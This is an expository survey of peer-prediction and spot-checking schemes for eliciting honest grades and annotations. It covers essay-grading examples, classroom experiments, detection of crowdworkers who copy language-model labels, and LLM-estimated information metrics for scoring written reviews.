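Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, treat Ben's mark as the outcome in a proper scoring rule. Ann reports only her own mark. The teacher knows how common good essays are and how accurate the graders are, and uses this to turn Ann's mark into a forecast of Ben's. The forecast chance that Ben says "good" is 78% if Ann reports "good" and 62% if she reports "weak". The teacher then scores the forecast against Ben's mark.

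If Ann finds an essay weak and believes that Ben is honest, she agrees with the 62% forecast. Reporting "good" would replace it with 78% and raise her expected Brier loss by (0.784 − 0.615)² = 0.028. Reporting "weak" for an essay she finds good raises her expected loss by the same amount. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, in which a grader who deviates alone does worse.

The scheme depends on the teacher having the right probabilities. Suppose the teacher wrongly believes that half of the essays are good. The two marks then become forecasts of 68% and 32%. After a weak impression, Ann's own estimate is still 62%, which is much closer to 68% than to 32%, so she does better by reporting "good".

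The scheme also has an equilibrium that rewards graders more than honesty does. If Ben marks everything "good", Ann's loss is 0.047 when she reports "good" and 0.148 when she reports "weak", so she marks everything "good" too. Honest graders have an average loss of 0.187. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two graders, two possible marks and a single task, every scheme of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward than honesty. Later researchers modified the scheme so that the honest equilibrium has a higher reward than any other, but *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) points out that the designer still needs full knowledge of the probabilities.

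### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) gets the missing probabilities from the participants. For example, everyone in a large class might mark the same essay and forecast how the class will divide between "good" and "weak". Each student receives a logarithmic score for the forecast. For the mark, the student receives the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its forecast shares, so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

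In the example, honest students who find the essay weak forecast that 38% of the class will mark it "weak", and those who find it good forecast 22%. If the essay really is weak, 80% of the class marks it "weak", against an average forecast of 34%, and that mark earns 1.22 bits. If the essay is good, only 20% mark it "weak", against an average forecast of 24%, and the same mark earns −0.28 bits. Ann, who finds the essay weak, thinks there is a 31% chance that it really is weak and a 69% chance that it is good, so she expects about +0.18 bits for marking it "weak" and −0.45 bits for marking it "good".

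Ann can hold a minority opinion and still do best by reporting it, because her own impression makes her expect more people to share it than the class as a whole predicts.

The proof requires infinitely many participants who start with the same beliefs. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and Kong and Schoenebeck note that it gives participants at least as much total expected pay as any other equilibrium. Several later schemes work with small groups, but most have no analysis of dishonest equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues object to the whole approach on practical grounds, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and forms that ask for forecasts are cumbersome.

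### Subtracting chance agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) has each grader mark several similar essays, so it doesn't need forecasts or known probabilities. Ann earns a point if she and Ben agree on an essay they both marked. She loses a point if her mark for a second essay matches Ben's mark for a third. Agreement on two different essays depends only on how often each grader uses each mark, so on average the penalty cancels the points Ann would earn by chance.

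Honest graders use "good" 74% of the time and "weak" 26%. If Ann finds an essay weak, Ben marks it "weak" 38% of the time, so marking it "weak" earns her an average of 0.38 − 0.26 = +0.12 points, while marking it "good" earns her 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. If she finds the essay good, "good" earns her +0.04 and "weak" −0.04. An honest grader earns 0.065 points on average. Two graders who mark everything "good" gain a point on the shared essay but lose that point on the other two, so they earn nothing.

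The graders must not know which essays count towards the reward and which towards the penalty, or they could agree on the reward essays and disagree on the penalty essays. Their honest marks must also be positively correlated. When there are only two possible marks, this ensures that the graders earn a strictly higher reward by both being honest than by any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both reverse every mark.

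### More than two marks

With a longer scale, graders can raise their scores by merging neighbouring marks. Suppose the marks are "weak", "fair" and "good". Compared with chance, Ann and Ben both find an essay weak 14 percentage points more often, and both find it fair and both find it good 5 points more often each. One finds it fair while the other finds it good 4 points more often than chance. Honest graders score 0.14 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.24. If both report "good" for fair essays as well, they score 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Neither gains by being the only one to merge marks, so honesty is still an equilibrium, but it no longer gives the highest score.

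Shnayder and colleagues examined how often this problem arises in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. They checked whether, when one grader gave a mark, another grader was more likely than usual to give that mark and no more likely to give any other. Under that condition, graders can't raise their scores by merging marks. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none with more.

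The correlated agreement mechanism rewards any pair of marks that occurs more often than chance would predict, and subtracts a penalty computed by the same rule. In the example, it counts "fair" and "good" as a match, so honest graders earn the full 0.28 and gain nothing by merging them. An honest grader's expected payment equals the total-variation information between the two graders' impressions, so the data-processing inequality limits what any distortion can earn.

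Merging "fair" and "good" still scores the same as honesty here, because the two are correlated with the same marks. The mechanism is only informed-truthful, which allows such ties as long as both graders do the reading. In about half of the 104 course questions, no two marks had the same pattern of correlations, so these ties could not occur.

The designer needs to know which pairs of marks are positively correlated, but not how strongly. Each grader needs at least two essays, and the two graders need three between them. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a slightly different version that works with two. A designer who doesn't know the correlations can estimate them by splitting the essays in half and using each half to set the scoring table for the other. The guarantee is then approximate, but the error shrinks as the number of essays grows.

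### Kong's determinant mechanism

Under both of these schemes, honesty is best only if the partner cooperates. If Ben reverses all his marks, an honest Ann earns −0.065 per payment in the two-mark example, and she can earn +0.065 by reversing hers too. Kong designed a mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy without any prior knowledge and with a finite number of tasks. For a scale with *C* marks, it needs two graders and 2*C* tasks, so four essays are enough for "good" and "weak". It works as follows:

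1. Both graders mark the same essays, in separate random orders and without communicating.
2. The teacher divides the essays into two batches, with at least *C* in each.
3. For each batch, the teacher counts how often each pair of marks occurs and takes the determinant of the resulting table. With two marks, this is the number of essays both call "good" times the number both call "weak", minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement.
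4. Each grader's payment is the product of the two determinants.

For example, if Ann and Ben both say "good" for six essays and "weak" for two, and disagree once in each direction, the determinant of the table of their answers is 6 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 11. If Ann marks everything "good", one row of the table is empty, so the determinant is zero.

The proof relies on the fact that determinants multiply. If Ann distorts her marks, the expected determinant for each batch is multiplied by the determinant of her strategy, which is the table of probabilities for each report given each impression. If she reverses a random 20% of her marks, her strategy's determinant is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. With two batches, her expected payment falls to 0.6² = 36% of what she would get by being honest, whatever Ben does. No strategy has a determinant above 1 or below −1, and only honesty and relabelling reach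 those limits. If Ben reverses all his marks, the determinants for both batches change sign and their product stays the same, so Ann has no reason to reverse hers.

With only four essays, however, the payments are extremely noisy. In the example with 90% good essays, an honest pair earns +1 about 1.6% of the time, −1 about 1.2% of the time, and otherwise nothing. The average payment is positive, as the theorem requires, but a single payment is almost no evidence of honesty, so a teacher needs far more essays to rank graders reliably.

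In 2026, Kong proved that some of the mechanism's limits are unavoidable. They apply to any scheme that works for every possible pattern of correlation, gives unrelated reports an expected payment of zero, and never lets a grader gain by distorting marks. If two graders use the same scale of *C* marks, such a scheme needs at least 2*C* tasks to pay anything on average. If one grader uses five stars and the other answers yes or no, the five-star grader's expected payment must be zero.

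Some informative graders also earn nothing. Suppose Ann's "fair" predicts Ben's marks exactly as an even mixture of her "good" and "weak" would. The determinant is then zero, even though her marks are related to his. If the designer only needs to deter relabelling and marks that ignore the essay, a simpler four-task scheme avoids this problem and works with unequal scales. But it doesn't deter merging. In one case with three marks, a grader who merges two of them raises the expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

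The dominance result also assumes that each grader applies the same rule to every essay. Students who see the whole pile at once may not do this, for example if they avoid failing everyone. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that honesty is then still a best response if the other graders apply a consistent rule, but is no longer dominant. Suppose half the essays are good, and Ann and Ben always form the same impression. If Ben writes "good, weak, good, weak" without reading, Ann's expected score is 0 if she grades honestly, but she scores 1 if she writes the same pattern. Both then score 1, compared with an expected score of only 1/4 each if both are honest. Giving each grader the essays in a separate random order stops them from matching a fixed pattern this way.

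### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What the designer must know | Tasks | Participants | Is honesty dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | That each impression makes the same mark most likely from a partner | 1 | 2 | No, an equilibrium |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | The probabilities of all pairs of impressions | 1 | 2 | No, a strict equilibrium |
| Prelec | Nothing, but participants also give forecasts | 1 | Infinitely many | No, an equilibrium with the highest total pay |
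| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That there are two marks, with positive correlation | 2 each, 3 in total | 2 | No, the best-paying equilibrium |
| Correlated agreement (Shnayder and colleagues) | Which pairs of marks are positively correlated | 2 each, 3 in total | 2 | No, a best-paying equilibrium, possibly tied |
| Mutual-information payments (Kong and Schoenebeck) | Nothing | Infinitely many | 2 | Yes |
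| Determinant mechanism (Kong) | Nothing | 2*C* | 2 | Yes, if each grader uses one rule throughout |

The schemes with several tasks also assume that the tasks are similar and independent, so that the same probabilities apply to each.

### Why a useless equilibrium always remains

None of these schemes eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody reports anything useful. If graders had to choose their marks without looking at the essays, the game would have an equilibrium, possibly with random marks, because every finite game does. It remains an equilibrium when graders can read the essays. If the others still choose their marks without reading, an essay's content doesn't help Ann predict those marks, so she cannot improve on her original choice. The argument applies to any payment that depends only on reports. Shnayder and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen (2014) for the general result.

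A dominant strategy doesn't solve this problem. If Ben ignores the essays, Ann expects zero from Kong's mechanism whatever she does, so she has no reason to read them. Kong and Schoenebeck find that a grader needs to believe that enough others are making an honest effort, and that the number needed is higher when grading takes her more effort.

A designer can still make honesty the best-paying equilibrium, so that graders who met beforehand to choose a plan would find none that paid more than honest grading. This removes a motive for collusion, but it doesn't ensure that graders who never meet will all choose honesty. The comparison also leaves out effort, so the payments must still be large enough to make reading worthwhile. And it covers only strategies based on the impression graders are meant to report, so graders who all go by length may earn more than honest ones.

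Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how often people settle on an uninformative equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues regard a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues as compelling evidence that the problem is real, but they also cite an experiment by Faltings and colleagues in which the problem did not appear. That experiment allowed many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to coordinate on one.

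### Borderline essays

A reader's impression of an essay is usually more detailed than "good" or "weak". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) represents the impression as a number, and the teacher announces a threshold above which graders should report "good". In the paper's main example, each impression is the essay's quality plus a personal error, both drawn from the same bell curve centered at zero.

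If the teacher sets the threshold at 0.1 and Ann's impression is 0.11, she should report "good". But her impression is probably a little too high, so the chance that Ben's is also above 0.1 is only 48%, and "weak" has the higher expected score under output agreement. If graders like Ann switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above that have the same reason to switch. This continues until everyone marks everything "weak". A threshold slightly below zero drifts the other way, until everyone marks everything "good".

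Subtracting chance agreement prevents this collapse, but the teacher still doesn't control the standard. In the bell-curve example, the threshold drifts back to zero wherever the teacher sets it, so graders end up passing half the essays. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for Kong's mechanism and for a small-group version of Prelec's. They propose asking graders to mark essays "low", "medium" or "high", scoring those marks with correlated agreement, and letting the teacher convert them into pass or fail. In the bell-curve model, this gives the teacher more stable thresholds to choose from.

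## What stops peer graders from agreeing on a shortcut?

Under peer prediction, graders who all go by an essay's length may earn more than those who read it carefully. Gao and colleagues showed that once graders have such a shortcut, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that reading carefully and reporting honestly earns the highest reward.

In their model, each grader has a careful signal that takes effort to obtain and a shortcut signal, such as length, that takes none and is the same for everyone. Each grader decides whether to make the effort and what to report.

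### The cheap-signal theorem

The theorem covers any scheme that calculates payments from reports alone, requires no advance knowledge of how graders' signals are correlated, and works for any number of graders, three or more. This includes output agreement, correlated agreement, and several schemes that also collect forecasts. It also includes Kong's later determinant mechanism, because that mechanism's guarantee concerns only what a grader does with a single signal. The theorem does not cover Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme, because the teacher must know the probabilities, or Prelec's, because it requires infinitely many participants.

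The theorem shows that, for every scheme it covers, there is some situation in which all the graders would be better off reporting a low-effort signal than reading carefully and reporting honestly. To prove this, suppose that the low-effort signal is correlated across graders in exactly the same way as the careful one. The reports of a careful class and a lazy class then have the same statistics, so both classes earn the same on average, but the careful class is worse off because it has spent more effort. Knowing how careful marks are correlated would help the teacher only if low-effort marks were correlated differently.

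The theorem doesn't show that every course is like this. Students still do best by grading honestly if the careful signal earns enough more than any low-effort one to make up for the effort. In peer grading the opposite seems more likely, because students agree about length more easily than about quality. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, correlated agreement would award 0.08 points per essay for reporting quality and 0.50 for reporting length.

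### Spot checks

A teacher can give students a reason to read carefully instead of using the shortcut by re-marking some of the essays. Suppose the teacher checks a random share *p* of a student's marks and awards one point for each checked mark that matches the teacher's. Unchecked marks earn a fixed number of points. If careful reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, it adds 0.3*p* points per essay on average. If the student needs at least 0.03 points per essay to make the effort, the teacher has to check at least 10% of the marks.

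Careful reading is then each grader's best strategy, whatever the other graders do. Tripling the reward would cut the required share to 3.3%, but grading usually counts for a fixed part of the course grade.

The share of marks the teacher must check also depends on how accurate the shortcut is. If grading by length alone matched the teacher's mark 75% of the time, reading would add only 0.05*p* points and the teacher would have to check 60% of the marks. If the shortcut were as accurate as careful reading, no amount of checking could deter graders from using it, but the teacher would have no reason to deter them.

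### Why adding peer prediction takes more checking

For marks the teacher doesn't check, graders can receive either a fixed payment or one that depends on how their marks compare with classmates' marks, which is called peer prediction. Gao and colleagues found that using peer prediction instead of a fixed payment never reduces the number of checks needed to guarantee that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium, and can increase it.

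Suppose unchecked marks earn a point for matching a classmate's, and the whole class grades by length. If Ann alone starts reading, she gains 0.3 points on average when the teacher checks her mark. When the teacher doesn't, she loses 0.5 points on average, because her marks match her classmates' only half the time. If the teacher checks a fraction *p* of the marks, reading is worthwhile only if 0.3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) is at least 0.03, so the teacher would have to check about 66% of them.

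The teacher could instead let grading by length remain an equilibrium but make it pay less than honest grading. Honest classmates' marks match 68% of the time, compared with 100% for classmates who grade by length, so the condition is 0.3*p* − 0.32(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.03. This still requires checking about 56% of the marks, compared with 10% under the fixed payment. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't change either figure.

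The general proof applies to any scheme in which the shortcut is an equilibrium and, ignoring the effort of grading, earns a higher reward than honesty when nobody checks the grades. Gao and colleagues verified that twelve published schemes meet these conditions, assuming a low-effort signal that takes each value equally often.

The comparison is a worst case because it assumes that Ann's classmates have already settled on the shortcut. If they read carefully instead, comparing her marks with theirs gives Ann a reason to read even without checks, because reading raises her chance of a match from 50% to 68%.

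### Checking some marks more than others

Checking every mark at the same rate is inefficient when most essays deserve the same mark. Suppose 80% of essays are good, students and teaching assistants each judge 90% of essays correctly, and the reward for a match is worth 25 times the effort of reading an essay. A careful student matches the assistant 82% of the time, but a student who marks everything "good" matches 74% of the time. Because the difference is only eight percentage points, an assistant would have to check half of the marks to make careful reading worthwhile.

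*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* bases the chance of a check on the student's mark and rewards only checked marks that match. In this example, it checks about 29% of "weak" marks and 10% of "good" ones. A student who marks everything "good" usually matches but rarely gets checked, while one who marks everything "weak" gets checked more often but matches only 26% of the time. Both earn 0.075 of the full reward per essay on average, the same as a careful student after subtracting the effort of reading. Any less checking would make one of the lazy strategies more attractive than careful grading.

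With three students per essay, an assistant has to mark only 18% of the essays instead of 50%. The share rises to just under 25% with ten students, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one student who says "weak".

The scheme sometimes has to ignore a mark the assistant has already given. If the assistant marks an essay because one student called it weak, using that mark to reward everyone who called it good would again make it more attractive to call every essay good. The paper proves that checking either all of an essay's graders or none takes more work from the assistant whenever one mark is more common than the other. The result covers only grading with two possible marks, and the teacher has to know how common good essays are and how accurate the graders are.

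### Classroom schemes

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class in which many students settled on the shortcut of giving every submission top marks. The 83 students each graded five classmates' submissions for each of 27 homework assignments, and earned credit for agreeing with the consensus. The early assignments were easy, so many submissions deserved top marks. Students then began giving top marks to everything, and by the 13th assignment about 60% were doing so. Those who graded carefully got low reviewing grades because they disagreed with the rest. The practice became much less common when the instructor announced a penalty, but it returned once the penalty turned out not to work.

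One remedy is for the instructor to mark some of the submissions. Students' grades are compared with the instructor's if they graded one of these submissions, and with their classmates' otherwise. In an example where a review takes five minutes, each student needs a 50% chance of grading a submission that the instructor also marks. If each student reviews five submissions, the instructor has to mark 13 in a class of 100, and more in a larger class.

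For larger classes, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange the students in a tree with the instructor at the top. Each student grades one submission that the person above also grades, without knowing which one, and loses points if their marks differ. This gives the students directly below the instructor a reason to grade accurately, which gives the students below them the same reason, and so on down the tree. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the penalty is large enough to justify the effort. The instructor's workload stays fixed however large the class is, but students near the bottom have to trust that everyone in the chain above them is grading honestly.

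De Alfaro and colleagues also propose a scheme with no instructor marks, which rewards students for agreeing with classmates and for giving varied marks. The scheme penalizes giving everyone top marks, but students who marked by length would agree perfectly and still give varied marks. The proof excludes this case by assuming that quality is the only feature of an essay that affects the mark a student gives it. They defend the assumption by arguing that students would never agree to a plan that gave some of them arbitrarily low marks. That is plausible for an explicit plan, but students could all favour long essays without discussing it.

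De Alfaro and colleagues tested the version with direct instructor checks in CrowdGrader, a peer-grading tool. Across 93 assignments before the checks were introduced, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they reviewed. On 31 later assignments where instructors or teaching assistants also graded, 11.3% did. Instructors who reviewed top marks put only 73% of them within 10% of the maximum, so the researchers go too far in concluding that unjustified top marks effectively ceased. The classes also weren't randomly assigned, so differences between courses may explain part of the drop.

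Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, deal with students who want to lower their rivals' grades. Their scheme, TRUPEQA, mixes papers the instructor has already marked in with ordinary ones, and students don't know which are which. Comparing a student's marks with the instructor's shows how harsh and how consistent that student is. If a student marks these papers five points too low, the scheme adds five points to that student's other marks. It also gives more weight to consistent graders and awards a bonus for bringing a paper's final score closer to the correct one.

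Harshness therefore neither helps nor harms the grader, so it meets the no-gain condition but not the strict cost condition. The correction works only if students grade both kinds of paper equally harshly, so they must not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

The researchers compared TRUPEQA with taking the median mark, a common method in large online courses, in two sessions with first-year computing students. They paid students by rank to encourage competition. By the third and final round, graders in both sessions were marking their classmates down by 13% to 17% of the available points. The median scored 4 of 27 students too low, while TRUPEQA's only error among 42 students was a score half a point too high. With so few errors, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. TRUPEQA seems to have corrected the harsh marking rather than discouraged it.

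### What people do when paid by peer prediction

The main laboratory test is *Trick or Treat* (2014), in which Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited players on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of three or four played children who each receive M&M's or gummy bears at a randomly chosen house. Each child tells a clown which candy they got, and the clown pays them by comparing their claims. The researchers ran about 100 games of 20 or 30 rounds under each of four payment rules. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

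Under one rule, each player earned $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's and an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest. By the end, 46% of the games had settled on M&M's and about 5% on honesty. Another rule paid the same whether everyone claimed M&M's or everyone claimed gummy bears, and 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

The other two rules were meant to discourage unanimous claims. Under one, any player could earn more by switching away from a unanimous claim. The other paid only $0.15 for unanimous claims, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Few of these games settled on a unanimous claim, but none settled on honesty. In contrast, two-thirds of the 411 people who played alone for a fixed payment were honest in every round.

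Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically. Grading essays is different because honest grading requires reading them, and a fixed payment gives students no reason to do that. The experiment shows that strangers can find a profitable shortcut without talking to each other, but it didn't test later schemes that compare marks across several tasks.

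Other evidence is mixed. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes an experiment by Radanovic and colleagues in a university course on artificial intelligence. Students rewarded through peer prediction graded quizzes more accurately than those under simpler schemes, but the experiment doesn't show whether they gamed less or worked harder. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a trial on long-term forecasting in which every group of Mechanical Turk recruits did worse on average than random guessing, so the trial provides little evidence about the incentives.

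### Do the payments measure grading quality?

Even if students grade honestly, their payments may not reflect how well they grade. A payment that is fair on average can be unfair to an individual student. As Burrell and Schoenebeck point out, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use the term "measurement integrity" for how reliably payments reflect the quality of each grader's reports.

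The study simulated classes of 500 honest students who each marked four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. It also used real marks from four semesters of an algorithms course. A simple baseline, which penalizes the squared distance from the average mark, ranked graders very well in the simulations and was among the best methods on the real data. Most peer-prediction schemes did worse than even output agreement. Without major changes, Kong's determinant mechanism would have given every student a reward of zero, because with eleven possible marks it needs two students to mark at least 22 of the same submissions.

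The baseline, however, is easy to game. A student can raise their rank by moving every mark halfway towards the expected class average, or by giving only top marks when most classmates do. The schemes that ranked honest graders best were therefore among the easiest to manipulate.

The best compromise combined a payment based on Shannon information with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. In the simulations, it generally ranked graders better than output agreement did, and none of the six manipulations that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried raised a student's rank on average. They didn't test agreeing on a signal that takes little effort to get, which they leave to future work.

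### Annotators who consult the same language model

Companies pay people to label data for training AI systems, for example by marking comments as toxic or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators can now get these labels from a language model, which gives them a signal that takes little effort to get and is much more detailed than an essay's length. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarization task.

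Their remedy is to pay graders only for agreement that a language model's answers don't explain. The requester asks the model the same questions and groups the questions by its answers. The requester then applies correlated agreement separately within each group, so the penalty is calculated from two different questions to which the model gave the same answer.

Suppose a model labels half of the comments toxic, and its labels match human judgment 70% of the time in each half. Two careful annotators each match human judgment 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two others copy the model's labels.

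| Average score per question | Correlated agreement | The same, within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators read carefully | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |

The copiers always agree on the same comment, but within a group their labels also match across different comments, so the penalty cancels the reward. The careful annotators keep most of their score because they agree about where the model is wrong. But an honest annotator who shares all of the model's opinions also earns zero, so the method works only if people's labels contain information that the model's lack.

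Zhang and colleagues tested the method on comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. The requester also used GPT-4. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheater. The low figures are 10th percentiles across different mixtures of cheaters.

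| Labels | Correlated agreement, average | Correlated agreement, low | Within groups, average | Within groups, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 84% | 75% | 85% | 81% |
| Offensiveness | 92% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| Toxicity | 89% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chatbot preferences | 70% | 43% | 85% | 77% |

The improvement is small for the three kinds of comment label and large for chatbot preferences, where ordinary correlated agreement sometimes ranked cheaters above honest annotators. The test measures how well the score detects simulated cheaters, not whether real annotators would stop cheating if their pay depended on the score. The models were GPT-4 and older or smaller ones, so the gap between human and model labels may be narrower with current models.

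The requester also needs to choose the right model. When the requester and the cheater used the same model, two people's labels were consistently more closely related to each other than to the cheater's, after controlling for the requester's labels. When the requester and the cheater used different models, the cheater's labels often kept much more of their correlation with human labels. Even two runs of one model shared some information that a third run didn't capture.

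This leftover correlation matters most when annotators combine the model's answers with their own. The method's practical guarantee covers annotators who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. But suppose two annotators read every comment and call it toxic if either they find it toxic or the model labels it toxic. Zhang and colleagues prove that such mixing can earn more than honest answers, and suggest that detecting it may require extensive checks against trusted labels.

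## Do information-based metrics resist manipulation of AI-written text?

An evaluator can measure the mutual information between marks by counting how often each pair of marks occurs. This doesn't work for written reviews because the same pair of texts almost never occurs twice, so researchers use a language model to estimate how closely two texts are related.

### Three ways to score a written report

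*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the probabilities that the teacher has to know in Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme. Its method, the generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM), puts Ann's review in the model's prompt and scores her by the logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to Ben's review of the same essay. The model gives a probability to each successive word or part of a word in Ben's review, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole review.

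Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, subtract the score that Ben's review would get without Ann's review in the prompt:

GEM = log P(Ben's review, given Ann's) − log P(Ben's review).

Suppose Ben's review consists of one remark, that the third chart contradicts the essay's conclusion. If the model assigns this remark a probability of one in a million without Ann's review in the prompt and one in a thousand with it, Ann scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the model's probabilities are right, her average score over many essays is the Shannon information between the two reviewers' reports. The subtracted term, the log probability of Ben's remark without Ann's review, doesn't depend on what Ann writes, so GEM and GPPM give her the same incentives.

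Two reviews can also help to predict each other because they share a style or a topic, so both methods first have a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard form. One variant also includes a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, in both prompts so that a reviewer gets no credit for repeating it. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested these precautions on 300 conference papers by replacing one human review of each paper with a review that a model wrote from the abstract alone. The average score did not fall without the rewriting step, but it fell by 0.19 standard deviations with that step and by 0.57 when the prompts also included the abstract. A GPT-4o judge rated the abstract-only reviews 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human ones.

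The choice of synopsis can change whether models or human reviewers score highest. Several large models outscored human reviewers when the prompts contained only the abstract. When the prompts also contained the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers had the highest score. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat such statements, while people leave them out to save effort.

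In TVD-MI, a language model called the critic plays the "same source?" guessing game described earlier. The score is the critic's true positive rate plus its true negative rate, minus one. If the critic correctly identifies 90% of the matching pairs and 95% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.85. Random guessing gives a score of 0.

For total variation, the best critic only needs to decide whether a pair of reports is more likely to come from one source than from two. For Shannon information, it must also estimate how much more likely. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that total variation is the only *f*-divergence for which such a yes-or-no critic is optimal. TVD-MI therefore works with any commercial chatbot, while GEM needs word probabilities that many providers don't reveal. But comparing every writer with every other takes many calls to the model, since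 30 writers require 870 comparisons for each source text.

### How far estimation errors let a writer gain

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, not to a language model's estimate of it. Suppose the expected score is never more than *e* away from the true information, whether or not someone has manipulated the report. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of metrics, show that manipulation can then raise the expected score by at most 2*e*:

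score after manipulation ≤ information after + *e* ≤ information before + *e* ≤ score before + 2*e*.

The middle step is the data-processing inequality. Suppose the estimate can be off by at most *e* = 0.05, and an honest report has mutual information of 0.30 with its partner. The honest report could score as low as 0.25, while a manipulated version with mutual information of only 0.29 could score 0.34. The writer would then gain 0.09 by making the report slightly worse.

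The bound is only useful if *e* is small for every manipulated text. An evaluator can check a model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, but can't infer much from that about its accuracy on reviews with strange formatting or many stock phrases. A writer who wants a higher score also has reason to look for texts where the error raises the score most.

TVD-MI has a tighter limit, because a poor critic can only underestimate the true information in expectation. A manipulated report therefore can't score higher than the information in the honest one, so the writer can gain at most what the critic missed in the honest report. If the true TVD-MI between honest reports is 0.80 and the critic detects 0.65, manipulation can add at most 0.15.

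Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for GPPM. Suppose Ben is honest, and the model's forecast of his review from Ann's honest one has a KL divergence of at most *ε* from the correct forecast. Then Ann can gain at most *ε* by misreporting. The bound holds because the logarithmic score is proper, so Ann loses points by misleading the model about Ben's review. But *ε* can be large for long texts. An average error of 0.05 bits per word adds up to 20 bits over a 400-word review, twice what Ann earned for the remark about the chart.

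These limits apply only if the writer works from what they have already observed, so they don't cover a writer who adds details that both reports will share.

### The certification ceiling

Instead of an estimate, an evaluator may want a guarantee that two sets of reports share at least a certain amount of information. Robertson and Koyejo prove a limit on such guarantees. Their theorem covers any method that sees *N* pairs of reports, has no advance knowledge of how reports are distributed, and uses only how often each pair occurs, not the wording. Let δ be the method's permitted error rate, *k* any positive whole number, and *m* = 2*kN*². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/*k*, the amount that the method certifies is no more than

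- 1 − 1/*m* for total-variation information;
- log *m* for Shannon information.

With 100 pairs and *k* = 10, *m* is 200,000. The ceiling is 17.6 bits for Shannon information and 0.999995 for total variation, whose maximum is 1. If δ is 5%, these ceilings hold at least 85% of the time.

The proof constructs a simpler distribution that the evaluator can't distinguish from the real one. The simpler distribution keeps the 100,000 most common pairs of reports and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next 100,000. There are 4,950 ways to choose two draws from a sample of 100, and each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the same uncommon pair twice. The chance of any such repeat is below 5% under either distribution. Without a repeat, the two samples look alike, so the method can't safely certify more information than the simpler distribution contains. That distribution has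 only 200,000 possible pairs, so it contains at most 17.6 bits.

The ceiling for Shannon information rises very slowly. Reaching 40 bits takes about 234,000 pairs of reports, and reaching 100 bits takes about 250 trillion. Robertson and Koyejo therefore prefer total variation.

Total variation is easier to certify partly because it barely distinguishes between large amounts of shared information. Two reports that share 17.6 bits can already score 0.999995 out of 1, so sharing 100 bits would add almost nothing. The theorem also gives only an upper limit and does not show that any method reaches it. Both GEM and TVD-MI use a model that processes the wording and draws on its training, and the theorem does not cover such methods. The theorem is a reason to try total variation, but only experiments can show which metric works better on real text.

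### Thirty ways to write a report

Robertson and Koyejo tested the metrics on two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and one set of conference papers for peer review. For each dataset, they prompted GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to follow about 30 strategies. They counted a strategy as good faith if it was faithful or changed only the style, for example by writing a summary as poetry. They counted it as problematic if it distorted the content, for example by altering facts or hinting at a conspiracy, or if it involved little effort.

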